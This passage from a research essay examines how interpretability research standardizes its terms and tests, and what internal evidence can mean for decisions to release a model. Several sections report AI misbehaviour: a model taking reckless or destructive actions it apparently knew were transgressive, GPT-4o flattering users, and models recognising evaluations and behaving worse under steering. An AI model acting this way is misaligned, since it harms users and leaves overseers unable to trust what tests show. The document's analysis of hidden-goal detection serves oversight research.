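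Audits for hidden goals may be turning into a boundary object. Sheshadri and colleagues use them to compare tools, while Zhong and colleagues use them to test whether a tool reveals anything that questioning the model would not. Wang, Bau and Wallace then used 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models to study what makes a test model realistic, moving from one group's precise version of the audit back to the general question.

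### Ways for a boundary object to fail

Several terms in this field do not qualify as boundary objects. This matters because a common objection is that the label fits any vague term that more than one group uses. If it did, calling "circuit" a boundary object would add nothing to saying that people define it differently.

In 2016, Lipton found that researchers used "interpretability" for several different ideas and rarely defined it. Without precise definitions, nobody could tell whether a result about one kind of interpretability mattered for another.

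"Completeness" has the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues each define it precisely, but they define different properties, so an explanation could do well on one definition and badly on another. The term therefore lacks the common identity across groups that Star and Griesemer require of a boundary object.

A boundary object can also fail because the infrastructure supporting it is too weak. *Re-examining the concept of boundary object* followed a medium-sized French university for four years as it introduced a system for managing accounting risks. The system only partly succeeded because its supporting infrastructure was insufficient, and introducing it created new uncertainty instead of reducing it. Barez and colleagues ask for five kinds of evidence, and their criteria could fail in the same way. If researchers have no common software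 or data for producing that evidence, two groups could report all five kinds and still have results that can't be compared.

*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) proposes measures of success for explanations that pass between people with different knowledge and authority, such as those involved in a medical diagnosis. The measures include "interpretive alignment" and "translational load". Neither was meant for research terms, but translational load is easy to adapt. For a published circuit, it could be the number of choices another laboratory has to guess before it can repeat the test. Going by Miller and colleagues' list, the maximum would be six, and a benchmark that fixes some of those choices reduces it.

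### Sparse autoencoders as a standardized package

Boundary objects explain how groups cooperate while keeping their own approaches, but not why many groups sometimes adopt one approach within a few years, as happened with SAEs. The spread of genetic methods in American cancer research is a better comparison for that kind of rapid adoption. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) attributed that spread to a "standardized" package.

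The package combined the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, known as oncogenes, with methods for copying, cutting and reading DNA. In the 1970s only specialists could use these methods, but by the early 1980s laboratories could buy the materials and follow recipes from manuals. Fujimura quotes the chemist Walter Gilbert on a student with no experience of DNA sequencing who worked out about 1,000 bases of a gene in seven months.

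Supporters of the theory said it unified earlier research on chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses. They suggested experiments that other laboratories could do with their existing skills, and gave away probes for finding the genes. One group had so many requests that a technician worked full-time making and sending probes. Scientists needed results quickly to win grants, and the package offered them new problems at a low starting cost. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. The category was new in 1983, so some of that growth may come from relabelling existing projects. Fujimura writes that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because others had.

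SAEs with public code and weights fit this description well. The theory was superposition, and the tool was a small network that laboratories could train themselves or download. The standard scores for sparsity and reconstruction gave researchers a steady supply of manageable problems, since a new design that improved those scores was publishable.

Gilbert's student confirmed the result by reading one strand of the DNA and then the other, but the usual SAE recipe had no such check. Laboratories that downloaded the same SAE had the same tool, but Paulo and Belrose found that following the same recipe twice could produce different features. So the package standardized the files and the scores much better than it standardized the findings.

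Fujimura was explaining why the oncogene package spread, not assessing whether its theory was true. At one conference, most of the biologists who heard a talk promoting it were impressed but could not judge the difficulties in the data. The popularity of SAEs is likewise weak evidence for superposition. Researchers have since treated superposition and SAEs separately. Cammarata disputes the theory, while Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding patterns in data, a use that doesn't require the latents to be the network's own units.

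### From ambiguous words to precise ones

The ambiguity of a boundary object may only be useful for a time. *Talking across purposes [sic] in social investing* (Morley, 2025) studied the British market for social investment between 2010 and 2023. Ambiguous terms let people with different incentives and beliefs work together, but Morley argues that misunderstandings eventually lead them to make the terms more precise so they can keep collaborating. The process went differently before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that it depends on how stable conditions are.

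Two years after Wang and colleagues published their criteria for circuits, Miller and colleagues showed how differently researchers were testing circuits. In 2025, the MIB benchmark standardized several of the testing choices and split "faithfulness" into two scores, each for a different goal.

By contrast, the meaning of "mechanistic" widened from reverse engineering to almost any study of a network's internals, and people who wanted the old meaning added the word "ambitious". This made the language more precise by giving one group its own term, but it did not give the field a shared definition.

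A likely reason for the difference is that researchers notice an ambiguous circuit score as soon as they try to compare two methods. An ambiguous name for the field causes less trouble, and it lets more people apply to the same workshops and funders. If this is right, people define terms precisely mainly when misunderstandings hinder something they want to do together.

### What the field has standardized

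*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) distinguishes four kinds of standards, and interpretability has made much more progress on some than on others.

| Kind of standard | Example from elsewhere | Nearest equivalent in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the properties of a tool or product | railway track of one width | ready-made test models and altered inputs |
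| Terminological: what words mean | the International Classification of Diseases | "latent" for the output of an SAE |
| Procedural: the steps to follow | a treatment guideline | the MIB benchmark's rules for testing circuits |
| Performance: the result to reach | a maximum rate of complications for an operation | almost none |

The last row shows that researchers increasingly agree on how to compute a score, but not on what score is good enough. Shi and colleagues proposed tests that a circuit passes or fails, but the later MIB benchmark ranks methods instead. A ranking helps researchers choose a method, but it doesn't show whether they can rely on the circuit that method finds.

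Timmermans and Epstein report that loose standards often work better than rigid ones, because people have to adapt standards to local conditions. But a standard can be too loose. The operating system UNIX was an obvious candidate for a common standard in the 1980s, but so many designers worked on different versions that it no longer offered compatibility between computers. Circuit faithfulness had a similar problem before 2025, since each study used a version that suited its own purpose and the results didn't combine.

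Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that people follow it. Doctors' organisations have published many treatment guidelines, with little effect on what doctors decide. By contrast, sociologists took up tests of statistical significance largely because their software included them. These cases suggest that a control such as a comparison with a random network will become routine sooner if a popular benchmark runs it automatically than if a survey recommends it. The BlackboxNLP competition gives some support, because every team that entered accepted the benchmark's procedure.

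Making a standard compulsory can lead people to comply only on paper. More than 775,000 firms held certificates for the quality standard ISO 9000 in 2006, but many Japanese companies complied without changing how they managed their work. A journal that required all five of Barez and colleagues' dimensions could likewise get five numbers from every author and learn little from them. People also don't always settle on the best standard. Timmermans and Epstein mention the clumsy QWERTY keyboard, and sparsity and reconstruction are an example from interpretability.

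Loconto and Demortain (2017), reviewing research on standards since the early 1990s, note that standardization produces new diversity as well as uniformity. For example, one entry in the BlackboxNLP competition must have used different circuits for the benchmark's two scores. Researchers had less reason to do this before the benchmark separated the two goals.

### Definitions from standards bodies

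Official definitions of explainability and interpretability exist. In its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. Under these definitions, most mechanistic interpretability research would count as explainability. In their 2022 AI vocabulary, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

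NIST's 2021 report on explainable AI separates explanations that are meaningful to their audience from explanations that accurately reflect how the system works. Researchers accept this distinction, which is very close to Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

None of the definitions at issue in the seven cases comes from NIST, ISO or IEC. Those bodies' definitions have to cover every kind of AI system and make sense to buyers and regulators, so they don't include methods for testing circuits or counting features. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, Star observed that administrators and regulators often try to standardize the movement between the loose and precise forms of a boundary object. A regulator who wanted to do that for interpretability would have to connect a phrase such as "important factors" to a particular measurement, and researchers have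 not yet agreed on which.

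## Whether fragmentation helped or hindered work relevant to alignment

The seven cases can't show what would have happened if researchers had agreed on definitions and tests sooner. The best evidence on that question comes from a neighbouring field that has never reached agreement, the history of benchmarks in machine learning, and a project in which many teams analysed the same brain scans.

### Explainable AI as a shield

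Explainable AI is the wider effort to make AI decisions understandable to users, regulators and other outsiders, with methods such as saliency maps and LIME. Its researchers also lack common definitions and measures. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) of the French data protection authority, CNIL, analysed over 16,000 of the field's papers to find out why.

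They found that literature reviews are at least five times as common among these papers as in comparable areas of computer science. Each review sorts the methods by different criteria, so the reviews compete instead of helping the field settle. The three had themselves proposed a classification in *The field of explainable AI*, an earlier presentation of the survey. They also found that proofs of what explanation methods cannot do had little effect on practice. Similar proofs in algorithmic fairness research did change how people framed their questions.

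Nearly 60 of the 100 most cited authors in explainability had published nothing on deep learning before they took up the subject. Few leading AI researchers took up explainability. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, only 10 appear anywhere in the database, and only one helped write any of the 100 most cited papers on explainability.

Berkouk and colleagues suggest that explainability research shields the people who build AI models from criticism, letting them carry on as before. In their account, funders, regulators and the public demand explanations for different reasons, and researchers on the margins of AI produce a new method for each demand. Because the demands keep changing, this also keeps explainability from settling. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't think anyone planned it. Their figures are good evidence that the people who explain models are not the people who build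 them, but much weaker evidence that the explanations deflected any criticism. Showing that would take examples of regulators or customers who accepted an explanation and dropped an objection.

Mechanistic interpretability also has many reviews and competing lists of criteria, but the division of labour that Berkouk and colleagues describe fits it poorly. Several of its leading researchers, including some who wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which build leading models. Many took up the subject out of concern about such models rather than to satisfy a regulator.

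The shield itself might carry over better, because a company that employs its own interpretability researchers can decide which findings to publish. Some of Anthropic's published findings are hard to reconcile with this. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Anthropic had also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked worse under steering than in ordinary tests. A company that wanted only reassurance would have had little reason to publish either finding. But Anthropic released both models, and candour can reassure people too. The hypothesis would be easier to judge if companies recorded which internal findings had delayed or changed a release.

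### Influence on language research

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested the complaint that interpretability has little effect on the rest of natural language processing (NLP). They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from the two main NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cite them or that they cite. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

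The number of interpretability and analysis papers at these conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most of their citations came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen 2023 interpretability paper has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen 2023 machine translation paper. Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered the work important. Among those who worked on other subjects, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do.

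Interpretability had less influence on the best-known work. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Respondents thought progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability, but still possible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they also read the field's ordinary papers, while outsiders see mainly the famous ones.

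These were the years of the attention dispute and the first circuits, so researchers evidently didn't need an agreed definition of explanation to influence neighbouring fields. Some of what spread was vocabulary, such as the "residual stream", which Mosbach and colleagues mention. People can use this picture of a transformer whatever they think an explanation is. But a citation shows only that someone used a result, not that it was right. Attention heat maps were also popular, even though researchers disputed whether they explained a model's behaviour.

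Some respondents saw the disagreement as a problem. When asked what was missing, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or a bigger picture, and 10% mentioned consensus on reliable methods. Mosbach and colleagues wrote that researchers urgently needed to agree on how to use and evaluate the methods. Many respondents valued interpretability as science in its own right (one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me.") and so questioned whether it should be judged by its influence on NLP.

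For alignment, the study is indirect evidence at best. Its citation network starts from conferences that the mechanistic community mostly avoided, and it leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's own publications. It also measures influence on research, which can be quite different from influence on safety. In August 2025 Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no safety success story. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter its users extremely. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. The Sonnet 4.5 case, later that year, is a better candidate, although it needed very little understanding of the model.

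### How benchmarks narrowed machine learning

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) provides the best historical evidence against early standards, although the first half of the history it covers supports early standards.

Until the late 1980s, AI researchers had many theories of intelligence and generous funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but no accepted way to tell who was making progress. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, programme managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Rival camps argued without resolving their disagreements, the technology disappointed its buyers, and the funding ran out.

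In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed giving every team the same task, scoring them on data they had never seen, and funding the winner. Charles Wayne organised the first such competition in 1987, on speech recognition. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical model won decisively. Linguists had dismissed that kind of model as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not changed their minds.

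Benchmarks then spread through machine learning, and for about 25 years several kinds of model competed on them. That competition ended after a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Larger networks trained on more data kept raising the scores, so the safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the current best network. Work on the other kinds of model stagnated. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats Koch and Peterson's explanation that benchmarks suited deep learning because its accuracy rises reliably with scale.

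The field gave up other things it had valued. Machine learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could credit a method for learning from little data. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. Researchers also came to accept models that nobody could explain, so the monoculture is one reason mechanistic interpretability has so much to do.

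If interpretability researchers had adopted a benchmark in 2022, they might have settled on one unit of analysis and one kind of ablation before anyone knew whether these were the right ones. Koch and Peterson describe a pattern that appeared on a small scale during the two years in which researchers improved the sparsity and reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

However, benchmarks alone didn't narrow machine learning. During the 25 years of variety, peer reviewers and theorists still rewarded simplicity and efficiency, and nobody had the data or computing power to make one approach dominant. The field narrowed once a few companies had both. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning a symbiosis, because benchmarks favored what deep learning did best, and deep learning was so opaque that it was hard to evaluate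 in any other way.

Benchmarks can also protect minority approaches. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks, the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning because there was so much stigma around it. The statistical speech model had won acceptance the same way. In interpretability, plain prompting and simple directions worked better on AxBench than the more fashionable SAEs.

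A benchmark doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Machine learning researchers put test data on the internet, even though statisticians advised keeping it locked away. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked anyway. But people evaluating speech recognition systems knew which words the speaker had said, while interpretability researchers seldom know the right answer unless they planted it. An interpretability benchmark can therefore reward the wrong thing for longer before anyone notices.

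### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (2020) shows what can happen when a field has no standard procedure. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the study's organisers gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task involving decisions under risk. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a particular feature of the task.

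No two teams processed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity had been very similar partway through the analysis. A cutoff can turn a small difference into opposite answers. If one team calculates 3.0 for a region and another calculates 3.2, a cutoff of 3.1 leads the first to answer no and the second yes. When the organisers pooled the maps from all the teams, they did find significant agreement about which regions were active. Researchers who bet on the outcome, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected more positive answers than the teams gave.

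The result is a warning for interpretability, where Miller and colleagues found a different set of choices in each of seven circuit studies. None of the seven involved dozens of teams answering the same question about the same model. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's auditing game, which had only four teams.

The brain-imaging study supports sharing data and questions more than it supports using a single method. If all 70 teams had followed one procedure, they would have agreed, and nobody would have learned how much the answers depended on the procedure. Some of the disagreement was probably avoidable. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) identify three pitfalls that contributed to disagreement in studies of this kind and suggest how to avoid them. The rest is hard to explain. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) still called its root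 causes an open question, and they released the results of 24 typical procedures on scans of 1,080 people so that others could look for those causes.

Pooling methods would be riskier in interpretability. It helps when each method is roughly right and the methods make different errors, but averaging does not remove an error they share. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribution methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks.

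### Evidence for a release decision

People who want to use interpretability for alignment need to agree on when evidence from a model's internals is strong enough to affect the decision to release the model. They can do this without a general definition of explanation.

Suppose that 1% of models trained in a certain way have a hidden goal. A detector that reads activations raises an alarm for 80% of the models that have the goal and for 5% of those that don't. Then

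P(goal | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

P(goal | no alarm) = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002

An alarm will usually be false, but it is still a good reason to investigate. If the detector raises no alarm, the risk that the model has a hidden goal falls from 1% to 0.2%. But if the detector catches only 20% of hidden goals, the risk falls only to about 0.8%, and the company has learned almost nothing. Researchers estimate the detection rate by testing models in which they planted a hidden goal, and the rate depends on how they planted it. Two companies could therefore agree on what a hidden goal is, use the same detector, get the same result, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

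Anthropic's 2026 documents contain explicit thresholds for some risks. The table shows how the company assessed Claude Opus 5.5. The first three rows come from the model's *System Card* (2026), and the last comes from figures that cheema took from a later card.

| Subject | Threshold or scale | Assessment of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: can help make known weapons; CB-2: can help make new ones | reaches CB-1, not CB-2 |
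| Automated AI research | a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI | not reached |
| Catastrophe from misalignment | a verbal rating | "low" |
| Internal recognition of tests | share of transcripts that score 6 or more out of 10 | 36% |

The first two thresholds are hard to measure exactly, but people can argue about whether a model has crossed them. The misalignment rating is harder to argue about. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change therefore followed from what models had done.

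Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the fuller argument as numbered claims. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment present in all situations is "very unlikely". In two supporting claims, Anthropic judges it "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment and "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately corrupted training. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can check an argument in this form step by step. But two readers who both accept "somewhat unlikely" may have very different probabilities in mind, and words can't be combined like the numbers in the hidden-goal example.

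The 10-point scale in the last row is the most precise use of internal evidence in these documents. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it. A score of 1 means there is no sign that the model recognised a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or above mean the recognition is connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or above rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

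The cutoff of 6 determines which transcripts are counted. A threshold for release would also need to specify what share of transcripts is too high, or what to do when the share rises. Anthropic made this kind of judgement about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it considered a rate of about 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to trust its picture of the model's behaviour. That rate counted transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so it isn't comparable with the later figures.

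cheema suggests a better quantity to measure. "Evaluation invariance" is the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognises every test and behaves identically in real use would score badly on awareness and still be safe to judge by its tests. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt to measure invariance, and the rise in misbehaviour it produced bears more directly on a release than any count of transcripts, provided the steering changed nothing else.

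Outside evaluators have mostly examined something different. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, assessed before the release of Mythos 5.2 whether the model could automate AI research. Using ordinary access to the model and information from Anthropic, METR concluded that full automation was unlikely. This was a judgement about capability, and METR didn't need to interpret activations to make it. Another evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That refusal comes closer to a threshold, since it at least marks a point at which good behaviour stopped counting as evidence.

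Researchers have not settled how much weight internal evidence deserves. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote that the field's standards were still evolving, and that it was unclear whether its methods could deal with failures that behavioural tests miss. They distinguished six research orientations, including the pragmatic and the ambitious. Even within one laboratory, findings vary widely in strength. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team asked readers to treat its preliminary results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. That is a sensible way to share ideas quickly, but anyone using such a result in a release decision has to find out how far it has been tested since.

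### The arguments for and against fragmentation

Those who think fragmentation helped can point out that nobody knew what the right standard was. Researchers moved from neurons to features, and some have since returned to neurons. A standard that fixed the unit of analysis at any point would have committed the field to a choice that many of its members later rejected. Linear probes and steering vectors were ready when SAEs disappointed because some people had ignored the fashion for SAEs, and the Sonnet 4.5 test needed nothing more elaborate. Despite his doubts about safety, Potts wanted the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way".

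This argument does not explain the slow spread of controls well. Adebayo and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones in 2018, but Heap and colleagues did not do so systematically for SAEs until 2025. Researchers can run that comparison however many methods they try, so the delay did not add variety. Nor did the rediscoveries that NLP researchers complained about. The argument also overstates how much variety contributed to the correction of SAEs, which came largely from benchmarks that scored many methods on the same tasks.

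The case that fragmentation hindered the field is strongest where someone has to act on the results. Koch and Peterson distinguish organic evaluation, in which researchers weigh a claim by many standards over years, from formal evaluation, in which a fixed test gives a quick answer. A biologist's theory about a bacterium can wait for organic evaluation, but a treatment based on it needs a formal test. Decisions about releasing a model are like the treatment in this respect, and the researchers at Google DeepMind who expected artificial general intelligence within two to five years had little time for organic agreement. Without an agreed way to draw conclusions from measurements, a company can interpret an ambiguous result to suit its schedule, and outsiders can't show that it was wrong.

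The main difficulty for this view comes from work on SAEs. Researchers agreed more on how to score SAEs than on almost anything else, and that agreement helped keep a weak measure in use for two years. The view also doesn't explain why interpretability gained influence in NLP while its researchers were arguing about attention.

Disagreement between research groups also does not explain why thresholds for internal evidence are missing. Anthropic set its own thresholds for weapons and for automated research without waiting for the rest of the field, and it could do the same for evidence from a model's internals. The greater obstacle is probably that nobody knows how often the methods miss a real hidden goal, since researchers planted nearly all the known ones. A larger, more realistic set of test models would help, and groups could build one together without agreeing on what a feature is.
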